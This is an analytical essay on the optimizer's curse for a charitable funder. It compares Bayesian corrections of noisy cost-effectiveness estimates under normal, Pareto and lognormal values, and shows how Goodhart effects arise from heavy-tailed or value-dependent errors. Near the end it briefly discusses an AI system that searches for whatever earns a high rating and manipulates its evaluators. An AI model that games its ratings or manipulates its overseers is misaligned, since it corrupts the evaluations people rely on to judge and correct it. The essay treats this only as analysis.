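A funder can try to get the prior from the estimates themselves. Their variance is τ² + σ², so if she knows σ, she can subtract σ² to estimate τ², though in practice she has to guess σ too. With thirty estimates and σ = 50, this works tolerably well. One standard error either way gives a τ between about 82 and 115, and a weight between 0.73 and 0.84. With σ = 200, the same calculation gives a τ between 0 and about 150, and a weight between 0 and 0.37. The method therefore works best when the estimates are already precise and need little correction. titotal makes a similar complaint about using track records, since good data on results tend to exist only where uncertainty was already small.

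A more careful version of this approach is to use a hierarchical prior, treating the mean and spread of true values as unknown and inferring both from all the estimates together. Gelman and his co-authors used one in their 2007 paper, as he recounts in *The optimizer's curse*. A hierarchical prior allows for the funder's uncertainty about τ, but it doesn't add to the information about τ in the thirty noisy estimates.

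Mudd and colleagues had better data, from Meta. They estimated a prior from past experiments and applied it to 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with uncorrected estimates, the standard correction reduced the average error, measured against the repeat results, by 12%, and their own method, which corrects large estimates less, reduced it by 21%. The repeat results are also noisy, so no method could have reduced the error to zero.

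Correcting large estimates less makes sense if the true values have long tails. The formula that does this performs well at Meta because some changes there have exceptionally large effects. In titotal's model, where values are normally distributed, the same formula would correct an estimate of 457 lives to 264, when the correct figure is 91. Titotal also found that the overstatement shrinks when true values have long tails. An AI-risk funder has nothing like 167 repeated experiments from which to learn whether the values of her options are distributed like those at Meta or those in titotal's model.

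Smith's objection does not, however, justify using the raw estimates, because that means giving them a weight of 1, which is right only if true values are spread infinitely more widely than errors. Replacing the calculation with a gut feeling doesn't avoid the problem either. Titotal argues that this adds a new way for the ranking to be wrong, and so could make the curse worse.

Smith's essay discusses a middle position taken by Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. Karnofsky thought that estimates needed a Bayesian adjustment, but that an explicit formula could rarely provide a reasonable one. He thought it was better to state one's intuition openly. Smith finds this odd, since anyone who can draw a prior can do the calculation. He suspects that Karnofsky's intuitions aren't really priors and that Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking.

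Smith offers no formula of his own, but he suggests preferring options that look good under several different models and funding some projects that produce results quickly, to learn how far the models can be trusted. The normal model supports the first suggestion. If four models have independent errors with σ = 200, averaging them reduces σ to 100 and raises reliability from 0.2 to 0.5. The improvement is much smaller if the models share their main assumptions.

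The funder can choose among equally noisy estimates without knowing the prior, but she needs it to compare a speculative intervention with a well-studied one, or to decide when to stop paying a fixed price for assessments.

Overestimating τ can do much more harm to the stopping decision than underestimating it. In the earlier case, where σ = 200 and each assessment uses resources that could have saved one life, the best search length gives a net value of 72 lives. A funder who believes that τ is 50 when it is 100 stops after about six assessments and still nets 60. One who believes that it is 200 searches through about 224 candidates and finds an option worth 131 lives, for a net loss of 93. She might stop sooner if she notices that the estimates vary less than she expected. Still, if values are normally distributed and the funder is unsure of the prior, she should lean towards a narrow one.

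### Adjusting the inputs instead

GiveWell makes its corrections earlier in the calculation, sceptically adjusting each input to a model before multiplying the inputs together (*How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, December 2023). One trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult incomes by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems too large given the treatment's small effects on outcomes such as years of schooling. It takes the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, since several good trials agree.

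The document responds to critics, including Noah Haber, who had won a GiveWell prize for his criticism. Haber proposed simulating the uncertainty in each estimate and ranking programmes by a low point in the resulting distribution, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell answers that its inputs already reflect what it believes after allowing for weak evidence, so a further penalty would count the same uncertainty twice.

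A fixed percentile can also penalize noise too little when applied to raw estimates. In titotal's mixed list of precise and noisy interventions, using the 20th percentile lowers the best noisy estimate from 388 lives to 220 and the best precise one from 194 to 152. The noisy option still ranks higher, although its corrected value is only half that of the precise one. The funder would have to use roughly the 10th percentile or lower to reverse the order, and she could work out which percentile to use only if she already knew the prior.

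GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because common sense is more useful there. Its analysts have some idea of how much a childhood treatment could plausibly raise adult income, but much less idea of how cost-effective a whole deworming programme could be. If the inputs are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, so analysts who correct each input properly don't need to correct the final estimate, however many programmes they compared.

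titotal is not fully persuaded. He thinks GiveWell examines each programme in isolation and leaves out its own selection among them, which may still favour the more uncertain ones. But he also thinks it would be a mistake to add a correction for the curse to the deworming estimate, because the 13% factor already deals with one of its causes. If the adjusted inputs were right on average given the evidence, selection would do no harm, so his worry comes down to whether the adjustments are complete.

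GiveWell acknowledges that some of its model's inputs are unreliable. The model reduced the benefit of insecticide-treated bed nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to account for insecticide resistance. It based these figures on tests so noisy that results within one country often ranged from 0 to 100%. The model also assumed that rotavirus causes 36% of young children's diarrhoea deaths in Bauchi, Nigeria, but only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar, even though the rotavirus vaccine had reduced severe gastroenteritis by 54% in an Indian trial. GiveWell planned to fix such inputs one by one, for example by moving each country's figure towards the regional average.

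GiveWell acknowledges that it can't show its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, because it rarely observes the true effects. A funder of AI-risk research would have even less evidence, but she could still adjust the inputs to her estimate. She might know roughly how often AI developers have adopted earlier safety techniques, even if she has almost no idea how much good a safety programme does per dollar. GiveWell also concedes that adjusting inputs can't make up for a missing one. If her model leaves out the chance that a safety technique also speeds up the development of dangerous systems, she could correct every other input perfectly and still overrate the programme.

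## Are the winners still overrated when true values are heavy-tailed?

Assuming normally distributed values simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out the outliers that make a long search attractive. When values are heavy-tailed, how much the top option is overrated depends on whether errors add to an option's value or multiply it. A true outlier needs almost no correction if errors add, but the correction can be very large if they multiply, as they do when an estimate is a product of uncertain guesses.

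### When errors add

Internet companies test product changes by showing them to a random group of users and comparing the results with a control group's. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, explain how to correct the estimates from such tests. They assume that each estimate equals the true effect plus a normal error, which is reasonable because the tests are randomised and very large. Their prior for the true effects is a Student t distribution, close to one fitted to data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. It roughly resembles a normal distribution in the middle, but its tails fall like those of a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.3.

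They calculate how large an estimate must be before a change is worth making at a given cost. A change is worth making when its corrected value exceeds its cost, so the corrected value of each threshold estimate equals the cost. For comparison, the last column gives the corrected values under a normal prior that roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data.

| Estimated improvement | Standard errors above zero | Corrected value, Student t prior | Corrected value, normal prior |
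|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |

Between the second row and the third, the estimate rises by half but its corrected value rises fivefold, because the larger estimate is much more likely to reflect a real effect. An error of 3.61 standard errors is about 39 times rarer than one of 2.39, while a true effect of the larger size is only about 2.6 times rarer than one of the smaller size. Correcting with the normal prior leaves every estimate at about 40% of its original distance from the mean, which is too high for the middling result and too low for the outlier.

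The curve also affects which changes are worth making. If a change costs nothing to make, Azevedo and colleagues would accept a p-value as high as 32%, far weaker than the usual 5% standard. If it costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, they would require a p-value of 0.85% or lower. Even a small cost rules out most middling results, because the correction shrinks their estimated gains so much.

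Their overview also gives a formula, known as Tweedie's formula, that shows where the curve comes from. If m(x) is the density of estimates at x and σ is the standard deviation of the errors,

corrected value = x + σ² × (slope of ln m at x)

The slope is negative in the upper tail, so the correction lowers the estimate. If values are normal, the steepness of the slope and the size of the reduction both grow in proportion to the distance from the mean. If values follow a Pareto distribution, the slope far out in the tail is about −(α + 1)/x, so the reduction is about (α + 1)σ²/x, which shrinks as the estimate x rises. With α = 2 and σ = 10, an estimate of 100 loses about 3 and an estimate of 200 loses about 1.5.

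In another simulation, titotal ranked thirty charities with an error standard deviation of 200 lives per million dollars, but drew their true values from Student t distributions with longer and longer tails. As the tails lengthened, the top estimate overstated the charity's true value by less, and with the longest tails it was fairly accurate. He explains that the best charity is then so far ahead of the second that ordinary errors can't close the gap. Skewing the distribution to the right hardly changed the result, because it left the shape of the upper end almost the same.

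Much of this result arises because longer tails also increase the spread of true values. If the scale of the distribution stays at 100 lives, the best of thirty charities typically saves about 200 lives under a normal distribution and about 1,400 under the longest-tailed version. An error of 200 lives is therefore about as large as the best charity's true value in the normal case, but only a seventh of it in the longest-tailed case. titotal notes that widening a normal distribution has a similar effect.

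Additive errors therefore hardly change a long search for outliers. The earlier Pareto case had α = 2, a minimum value of 1 and a price of 0.01 per assessment. With exact measurement, the funder searches until she finds an option worth at least 100, which takes 10,000 assessments on average. If her errors have a standard deviation of 10, five times the average intervention's value, she should search until she finds a corrected value of at least about 99, which still takes about 10,000 assessments.

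A short search doesn't protect her this way. The best of thirty options is worth 9.7 on average, but the largest of thirty errors averages 20, so the top estimate would be mostly error, however heavy the tail.

### When errors multiply

If a funder estimates the value of an AI safety programme by multiplying several inputs, mistakenly doubling one of them doubles the result. *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, an essay on correcting charity estimates, also argues that the factors behind cost-effectiveness seem to multiply, so errors tend to be multiplicative too. An option worth 1,000 then has errors a hundred times as large as those for an option worth 10, so being far out in the tail no longer makes an estimate more trustworthy.

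The product of many independent errors tends towards a lognormal distribution. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the error in the natural logarithm of the estimate. With σ = 1, estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying three independent inputs, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.8, is enough to produce an error of this size.

Suppose that true values follow a Pareto distribution and that estimates are right on average. Write x for the estimate and v for the true value. The mean of a lognormal variable is e^(σ²/2) times its median, so for x to be right on average, the error in ln x must have a mean of −σ²/2. By Bayes' rule, the density of ln v given x is proportional to

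e^(−α ln v) × e^(−(ln x + σ²/2 − ln v)² / (2σ²))

The first factor reflects how rare large values are, and the second how likely the error would have to be. Completing the square shows that ln v has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and mean

ln x + σ²/2 − ασ²

Going from the mean of ln v to the mean of v adds another σ²/2 to the exponent. The result is

corrected value = x × e^(−(α − 1)σ²)

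At α = 2 and σ = 1, the corrected value is 0.37 times the estimate, whether the estimate is 100 or 100,000. The formula holds only for estimates well above the minimum value, since no option can be worth less than that. In this example, it is accurate to about 2% for estimates above 33 times the minimum.

| Typical size of error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.6 (σ = 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
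| Factor of 2.7 (σ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Factor of 4.5 (σ = 1.5) | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Factor of 7.4 (σ = 2) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

The table shows the share of an estimate that remains after correction. A heavier tail makes the correction smaller, because large true values are then less rare compared with moderate ones that a lucky error has inflated. The size of the errors matters even more, because the correction depends on σ².

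Astronomers use the same calculation to estimate the masses of galaxy clusters. Heavy clusters are much rarer than light ones, so a cluster that looks heavy is more likely to be a lighter one whose mass was overestimated than a heavier one whose mass was underestimated. Astronomers call this Eddington bias. *Calibrating the Planck Cluster Mass Scale with Cluster Velocity Dispersions* (Amodeo, Mei and colleagues, 2017) corrects for it in a study of 17 clusters detected by the Planck satellite.

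*A Model for Multi-property Galaxy Cluster Statistics* (Evrard, Arnault and colleagues, 2014) derives the reduction in the average logarithm of mass as the slope of the distribution times the variance of the error, which is the ασ² above. It puts the slope at 1.97 for one group of clusters, close to α = 2. When astronomers estimate mass by counting a cluster's galaxies, the error in the logarithm is 0.45, and a cluster's typical mass is about a third lower than the estimate. A better way of counting reduces the error to 0.23, and the typical mass is then only about a tenth lower than the estimate.

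### How long to search with Pareto values

If the assessments and the grant come out of one budget, multiplicative errors don't change how long the funder should search. They reduce the value of the option she picks by the same proportion however long the list is, provided it is long enough for the formula to hold. The best share of the budget to spend on search is still 1/(α + 1), which is a third when α = 2.

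However, she does less good with the money. At α = 2, the best of 1,000 options is worth 56 on average. With σ = 1, the highest estimate averages about 92, but the option with that estimate is worth about 34. She therefore gets 61% of the value she would have got with exact measurement, and only 37% of the value she estimated.

If each assessment has a fixed price, the errors shorten the search. With α = 2 and σ = 1, high corrected values are only 0.37 times as common as equally high true values, so the expected gain from one more assessment falls from 1/R to 0.37/R. Setting this equal to the price of 0.01 gives R = 37. An option with a corrected value of 37 has a raw estimate of 100. Estimates above 100 are 2.7 times as common as true values above 100, because errors raise the estimates of many lesser options. The average search falls from 10,000 assessments to about 3,700, and the chosen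 option is worth 74 on average instead of 200.

A funder who treated the estimates as true values would search for longer, as in the normal case. Measurement error makes estimates above any high value 2.7 times as common as true values above it, so she would overestimate how common very valuable interventions are and hold out for an estimate of 272. Finding one would take about 27,000 assessments and cost 272, but the intervention would be worth only 200 on average, so she would do better to fund the first one she came across.

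### When values are lognormal

A lognormal distribution also has a heavy tail, but its tail gets thinner further out. Suppose that the logarithm of true value has a standard deviation of τ and measure values in multiples of the median. For simplicity, suppose too that the error in the logarithm now averages zero. Both logarithms are then normal, so the correction for normal values applies to them. With the reliability h² calculated from τ and σ as before,

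corrected value = x^(h²) × e^(h²σ²/2)

The first term shrinks the logarithm of the estimate towards the logarithm of the median. The second converts the resulting median into a mean. With τ = σ = 1.5, h² is one half, so the first term is the square root of the estimate and the second is 1.75.

| Estimate (multiple of median) | Corrected value | Share of estimate that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 55% |
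| 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 175 | 1.8% |

If the estimates were right on average, an estimate of 1,000 would have a corrected value of 97 instead of 55. This assumption changes how the funder should read a raw estimate, but not the ranking or the best length of search, because it multiplies every estimate by the same number.

The discount grows because a lognormal distribution behaves like a Pareto distribution whose α rises with value. At v times the median, the matching α is ln v/τ². With τ = 1.5, it is about 1 for an option worth 10 times the median, 2 at 90 times and 3 at 850 times. Evrard and colleagues get the same result for clusters when they let the slope of the mass distribution steepen. The estimated logarithm of mass then shrinks by a constant factor, in addition to the earlier shift.

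*Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* applies this kind of shrinkage to an old GiveWell estimate that malaria nets save a year of healthy life for $45. That is 2,222 healthy years per $100,000, which has a base-10 logarithm of 3.347. The essay assumes that GiveWell's estimates capture 90% of the variance in true values, so it multiplies the logarithm by 0.9 and converts back, which gives a cost of $97 per year. At 80%, the cost is $210. If the estimate for a hypothetical charity trying to build friendly AI captured only 10% of the variance, it would have to exceed 10²⁵ healthy years per dollar for the charity to beat malaria nets.

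These figures depend on the choice of units. Shrinking a logarithm towards zero shrinks the value towards one, so the essay in effect assumes that a typical intervention saves one healthy year per $100,000. If it had counted healthy years per $1,000, the same steps would have given $61 for malaria nets and a threshold of about 10⁹ healthy years per dollar for the AI charity. An error in the assumed median matters most for the estimates that need the most shrinking. The essay acknowledges that the correction requires the mean of the distribution, but suggests that the exact figure matters less for estimates far above it. The funder doesn't face this problem with a Pareto tail, because the discount doesn't depend on the units or on what the typical intervention is worth.

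When values are lognormal, the funder should search less if her assessments contain errors, under both kinds of budget. With τ = σ = 1.5, the corrected values are also lognormal, but the standard deviation of their logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1.06. If one budget would pay for 1,000 assessments, she should spend about 25% of it on search, compared with about 31% if she could measure exactly. If she took the raw estimates at face value, she would spend about 37%. When each assessment instead costs a hundredth of the median intervention's value, errors reduce the average search from about 17,000 assessments to about 2,200.

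### Telling a Pareto tail from a lognormal one

Azevedo and colleagues say that one of the first questions a firm should ask is whether its values have thin or fat tails. For a funder with few results, it may be harder to tell one fat tail from another. In a lognormal distribution with τ = 1.5, for example, one option in ten is worth more than 6.8 times the median, and one in a hundred more than 33 times. A Pareto tail with α = 1.47 passes through both points and stays within about 8% of the lognormal values between them. But at one option in ten thousand, the lognormal value is 265 times the median and the Pareto value about 750 times. At one in a million, they are about 1,250 and 17,000 times the median.

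A funder who has assessed thirty interventions has probably seen about three from the top tenth and none from the top hundredth. Even if she measured them exactly, she couldn't tell these two distributions apart. With errors of σ = 1, averaging zero in logarithms, they give these corrected values:

| Estimate (multiple of median) | Lognormal values | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 830 | 3,800 |
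| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 380,000 |

If each assessment costs a hundredth of the median value, the best search takes about 5,200 assessments on average when values are lognormal and about 28 million when they have a Pareto tail. Nobody could carry out 28 million assessments, so in practice a funder who believed in the Pareto tail would assess everything she could find. With a shared budget that would pay for 1,000 assessments, the best share to spend on search is about 27% for the lognormal distribution and 40% for the Pareto tail. If she spends 40% when values are lognormal, she loses only about 5% of the good she could have done.

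Some distributions look lognormal in one range and Pareto in another. *Cluster Cosmology Redux* (Norton, Adams and Evrard, 2023) describes the masses of the dark matter halos around groups and clusters of galaxies with a curve that steepens like the tail of a lognormal distribution. Below the fitted masses, the distribution becomes a power law, as in a Pareto distribution. Extending that power law to the heaviest halos would greatly overestimate their number.

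MichaelDickens (2016), in *On Priors*, considered which of the two shapes better fits charitable interventions. He thought published cost-effectiveness estimates from the Disease Control Priorities Project, which covers global health, looked "sort of like" a lognormal sample. But he thought there were too few estimates to settle the shape, and the project had included only interventions that were already getting attention. He leaned towards the lognormal because an action's effects plausibly multiply as they spread.

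For well-studied charities, his choice hardly mattered. He measured value in multiples of what GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, achieves per dollar. An estimate of 11 for a malaria charity, typically wrong by a factor of two, became 6.8 to 9.4 under his Pareto priors and 5.8 to 10 under his lognormal ones. For AI safety, he started from an estimate of 10⁴⁰, typically wrong by a factor of 100. A Pareto prior with α = 3 reduced this to 9.4 × 10¹⁶, while his preferred lognormal prior reduced it to 225. (The lognormal figure is a median. The mean, which is the right comparison, is about 420.)

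MichaelDickens rejected the Pareto prior largely because he couldn't believe that a dollar given to AI safety was worth as much as $94 quadrillion given to GiveDirectly, though he conceded that this "isn't great reasoning". A lognormal prior can also produce such results. His widest one, with three times the spread of the one he preferred, still valued AI safety at 2.5 × 10¹⁴. The figure of 225 therefore depends at least as much on the prior's narrow spread as on its lognormal shape. He chose that spread partly because it gave reasonable answers for malaria nets and animal charities.

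In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman objected that a model with a fixed distribution can't adjust to evidence that the distribution is wrong. He proposed a mixture of several distributions, with weights that change as evidence comes in. MichaelDickens replied that he hadn't done the calculation, but expected even a mixture of 90% lognormal and 10% Pareto to give much more credence to high estimates.

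The two distributions that agree at the top tenth and top hundredth support his claim. Suppose the funder gives the lognormal a weight of 90% and the Pareto tail 10%, with σ = 1 as before. An estimate of 100 is about equally likely under both, so it leaves the weights almost unchanged. An estimate of 10,000 is about twenty times as likely under the Pareto tail, which raises that tail's weight to about 69%. The corrected value is about 2,900, much closer to the 3,800 she would get from the Pareto tail alone than to the 830 she would get from the lognormal alone. But this calculation assumes that σ is known. A funder who is also unsure how large her errors can be might reasonably take an estimate of 10,000 as evidence of an enormous mistake.

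## What if the errors have heavier tails than the values?

In the cases so far where all options were equally noisy, a higher estimate always meant a higher corrected value, even when most of the difference between estimates was error. But if very large errors are more common than very large values, then past some point the funder should expect less from an intervention the higher its estimate is.

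### An extreme value or an extreme error?

An estimate is the sum of a value and an error, so a very high estimate requires a high value, a large error or some of each. Suppose that values and errors are independent, that both follow a standard normal distribution, and that an intervention has an estimate of 6. A value of 3 with an error of 3 is then about 8,100 times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 6, because two moderately rare events together are much more likely than one extremely rare event. A funder who picks this intervention can expect a value of 3, which is half the estimate but well above the average of 0.

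*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023) compares this with a case in which both densities fall as e^(−√|x|), which gives much heavier tails. One extreme event is then more likely than two moderate ones. If the estimate is 100, a value of 100 with no error and an error of 100 with no value are each about 63 times as likely as a value of 50 with an error of 50. The estimate is probably almost all value or almost all error. If the errors spread twice as widely as the values, error becomes the more likely explanation as the estimate rises, and eventually almost the only one.

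The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Thomas and Kwa prove two results, both assuming that errors are independent of values, about a funder who considers only options whose estimated value is above some threshold and keeps raising the threshold.

- If the errors are heavy-tailed, and large errors outnumber large values by a factor that grows faster than the threshold itself, the average value of the remaining options falls back to the average of all options.
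- If the tail of the errors is lighter than exponential, as a normal tail is, the average value of the remaining options rises without limit, provided that values have no upper bound.

In the first case, extreme selection does no more good than choosing at random. One commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", since the funder does no worse than if she had chosen at random. Thomas and Kwa agree that independence rules out a worse average result. But the funder has also paid for the search, and a random intervention may be worth very little.

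Pareto tails show why the first result needs more than a slightly heavier tail. Write α_v for the tail index of the values and α_e for that of the errors. If α_v is larger, the chance that an extreme estimate x reflects an extreme value falls as x^(−(α_v − α_e)). When it does, the intervention is worth about x. Genuine outliers therefore add an amount to the corrected value that changes as

x × x^(−(α_v − α_e)) = x^(1 − (α_v − α_e))

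| α_v − α_e | Chance that an extreme estimate is genuine | Corrected value as the estimate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Rises towards 1 | Approaches the estimate, in proportion |
| Between 0 and 1 | Falls towards 0 | Rises without limit, but as a shrinking share of the estimate |
| Above 1 | Falls towards 0 | Falls back to the average value |

For example, suppose α_v is 2.5 and α_e is 2. Far out in the tail, quadrupling an intervention's estimate halves the chance that it is genuine, but a genuine one is then worth four times as much, so that chance's contribution to its expected value still doubles. A funder in this position should still prefer the intervention that looks best, even though she will usually be wrong about it.

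In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same question through the correlation between estimates and values among the top options. They report that this correlation turns negative whenever the errors have the heavier Pareto tail. However, the constant in their formula has the sign this result requires only if the two tail indices differ by more than one. With α_v = 3.5 and α_e = 3, the constant has the opposite sign and the correlation stays positive, which agrees with Thomas and Kwa's condition.

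Their clearest case has values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with Pareto errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the selected options rises at first, then drops sharply, back to the average of all the options. The drop happens because a Pareto error that passes a threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose α_e is 2.5 and the funder considers only options with estimates above 4. A worthless option needs an error of at least 4 to qualify, and its estimate then averages 6.7. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 3, and its estimate then averages 6.0, so the worst of the qualifying options tend to have the highest estimates.

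The point at which stricter selection starts to do harm depends heavily on how the values are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that, with evenly spread values and fairly small errors, harm began when roughly one option in a few hundred was selected. When they gave the values a lighter Pareto tail than the errors had, harm began only at about one in four million. No funder will ever assess four million interventions, so a result about ever stricter selection may not apply to a realistic search.

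### A few wild errors

The same reversal can happen on a short list if a few assessments are much less accurate than the rest. Suppose values follow a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 in 95% of assessments and 10 in the other 5%. The funder knows these figures but can't tell which assessments are in the 5%.

If she knew that an assessment was an ordinary one, she would multiply its estimate by 1/2. If she knew that it was a bad one, she would multiply it by 1/101. Since she doesn't know,

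corrected value = P(ordinary | x) × x/2 + P(bad | x) × x/101

Estimates from ordinary assessments have a variance of 2, and those from bad ones have a variance of 101. An estimate of 5 is therefore about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean for an ordinary assessment but only half a standard deviation for a bad one. Although bad assessments are much rarer, Bayes' rule gives a 77% chance that this estimate came from one.

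| Estimate | Chance that the assessment was bad | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 27% | 1.47 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.61 |
| 8 | Over 99.99% | 0.08 |

The corrected value peaks at about 1.53, when the estimate is about 3.65. An intervention with an estimate of 8 is worth less, on average, than one with an estimate of 1.

Strictly speaking, these errors don't have a heavy tail, because a mixture of two normal distributions has a tail lighter than exponential. Thomas and Kwa's second result therefore applies, and the corrected value must eventually rise again. It starts rising at an estimate of about 7, but so slowly that it doesn't return to its level at 3.65 until the estimate reaches 155. An estimate that high would require an error of more than fifteen standard deviations even in a bad assessment, so the mixture behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution over any range of estimates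 the funder will see.

Mixtures like this arise whenever analysts don't know how accurate their methods are. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, imagines a research director who uses trials to choose among 2,000 health interventions, and suggests that measurement noise might have a fatter tail than a lognormal distribution. A commenter objected that experimental error should be normal, by the central limit theorem, and that exceptionally good interventions would then stand out clearly. Neyman replied that he meant the director's uncertainty about the standard deviation of the error. Each error may well be normal, but a director who doesn't know its standard deviation has to average over several possibilities, and the resulting distribution has a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

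The reversal can also occur when errors multiply. Suppose the figures in the example are natural logarithms, with values measured in multiples of the median. An estimate of 55 is then corrected to about 7.4, one of 148 to 4.9, and one of about 3,000 to 1.8. The bad assessments would typically be wrong by a factor of about 22,000, which is extreme, but an estimate that multiplies several guesses about the distant future could be that wrong.

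### Ranking by raw or corrected values

If corrected values always rise with estimates, ranking interventions by raw estimates gives the same top choice as ranking them by corrected values. A few very large errors make the two rankings differ, and a longer search can then make the top choice by raw estimates worse.

The table below uses the same mixture of errors.

| Options assessed | Average highest estimate | True value of the option with the highest estimate | True value of the option with the highest corrected value |
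|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 30 | 6.4 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| 60 | 9.1 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 300 | 17 | 0.18 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0.22 | 1.53 |

A funder who ranks by raw estimates does best with about fifteen options. There is a fair chance that a list that short contains no bad assessment high enough to beat all the ordinary ones. A list of sixty usually contains one, so she chooses a badly assessed option. Doubling the list from thirty to sixty raises her top estimate by 2.7 and lowers the value of her choice by 0.24. The value of her choice recovers slightly at 1,000 options because nearly all her leading candidates by then have bad assessments, which still contain a little information.

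A funder who corrects her estimates properly and ranks options by the corrected values can't lose from a longer list, apart from what it costs. Another option changes her choice only if its corrected value is higher than that of every option she already has, and then she gains, on average, by switching. But the gain is small, since the second thirty assessments add 0.11, compared with about 0.20 if every assessment were an ordinary one. After sixty options, no realistic number of further assessments could add more than about 0.12, because she is unlikely to see an estimate with a corrected value above 1.53.

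Correcting the estimates also changes the stopping rule from a minimum estimate to a range of estimates. Suppose each assessment costs 0.01 in units of value. The reservation value for corrected values is then about 1.13. Only estimates between about 2.3 and 4.5 have corrected values that high, so the funder should accept an intervention with an estimate of 4 but keep searching after one with an estimate of 6. On average, she makes about 20 assessments, at a total cost of 0.2, and funds an intervention worth 1.33.

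A funder who takes the estimates at face value would keep searching until she found one of about 16.7, which would take about 420 assessments on average. She would spend 4.2 on the search and end up with an intervention worth 0.2. She couldn't tell from her results that anything was wrong, because her best estimate would keep rising throughout.

Stopping early would give the funder some protection, but the best point to stop depends on how common bad assessments are. If she ranks by raw estimates, she should assess about fifteen options when 5% of assessments are bad, and about fifty when 1% are. After thirty assessments, she would expect to have met 1.5 bad ones at the higher rate and 0.3 at the lower, which is too few to tell the rates apart. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers training AI systems similarly can't find out in advance where further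 optimisation will start to do harm, and conclude that there should be a limit on it. A shorter list limits the damage, but it also gives up part of what the funder could gain by ranking correctly. She would do better to set aside estimates that look too good until she knows how the analysts arrived at them.

### When errors depend on values

So far we have assumed that the error in an intervention's estimated value is independent of its true value. If it isn't, even light-tailed errors can be dangerous.

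In the comments on the 2023 essay, Thomas said he wouldn't be surprised if light-tailed errors were still safe without independence, as long as they were light-tailed at every level of value. A reply gave a counterexample in which values follow a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for interventions worth between −1 and 1, and the estimate is exact for all others.

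An estimate of 2 then has a corrected value of about 0.87, an estimate of 3 about 0.45 and an estimate of 4 about 0.29. Interventions that are really worth 4 are so rare that an estimate of 4 is much more likely to come from a mediocre intervention with a large error. As the estimate keeps rising, the corrected value approaches 1, not zero as the reply stated, because the mediocre interventions closest to 1 need slightly smaller errors than the rest, and this advantage grows with the estimate. The main point still holds, since even an enormous estimate implies only a mediocre value.

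If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every intervention, the corrected value would be a fifth of the estimate and would rise with it without limit. Removing the errors from the best and worst interventions therefore makes a very high estimate less informative. According to the reply, light-tailed errors are safe only if analysts overestimate excellent interventions as readily as mediocre ones. That may not hold if analysts study excellent interventions more and so estimate them more accurately.

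Without independence, we also lose the guarantee that selection is no worse than choosing at random. Thomas and Kwa ask their readers to construct a case in which unbiased estimates lead to disaster. In their own solution, good interventions have exact estimates, while a bad one worth v has an error of either v² − v or −(v² − v), with equal probability. An intervention worth −10 is equally likely to have an estimate of 100 or −120, which average to −10. Large values of either sign are exponentially rare in this model, so an intervention worth 100 is far less common than one worth −10 with an estimate of 100. The higher the estimate the funder selects, the more harm she does on average.

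The errors in that example grow with the harm, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same thing can happen even if errors have the same variance at every level of value, as long as they have heavier tails where the interventions are worse. Some interventions meant to reduce AI risk could do harm, for instance by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. It would be a serious problem for the funder if the most harmful proposals were also the ones analysts could misjudge most badly.

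A reviewer commenting under the 2023 essay praises the mathematics but finds the independence assumption implausible for most applications. The reviewer argues that estimates tend to fail when used outside the conditions that made them reliable. For example, an expert can usually judge a plan for making AI safe by reading it, but not if the plan contains "superhumanly clever manipulation". The resulting error would not resemble independent random noise.

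Thomas and Kwa had acknowledged much of this. They expect ambitious plans to vary more in value and to be harder to evaluate, which would make both values and errors more extreme for the same plans. But they note that a formal proof can be both valuable and easy to check.

The reviewer's objection is weaker for a funder choosing among existing proposals than for a powerful AI system that searches for whatever earns a high rating, because most proposals weren't written by anyone with superhuman powers of persuasion. But applicants compete for money, and those with weak projects have more to gain from polishing the application than from describing the project accurately. If the funder corrects her estimates with a formula that assumes errors are independent of value, she may still rank weak projects too high, and the more applications she invites, the more likely a weak project is to rank first.

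## Is it better to look for new options or to check the leading ones?

A funder who has time for one more assessment can use it to reassess one of her leading options instead of assessing a new intervention. She may find that she has overrated the leader and that the runner-up is better.

### Accuracy when values are normal

In the normal model, if true values have a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars and errors have a standard deviation of 200, the best-looking of thirty options is worth about 91 lives per million dollars on average. Assessing 1,000 options instead raises this average to about 145. Keeping thirty options but cutting the error to 50 raises it to about 183. With the original errors, the funder would need more than 25,000 options to do as well.

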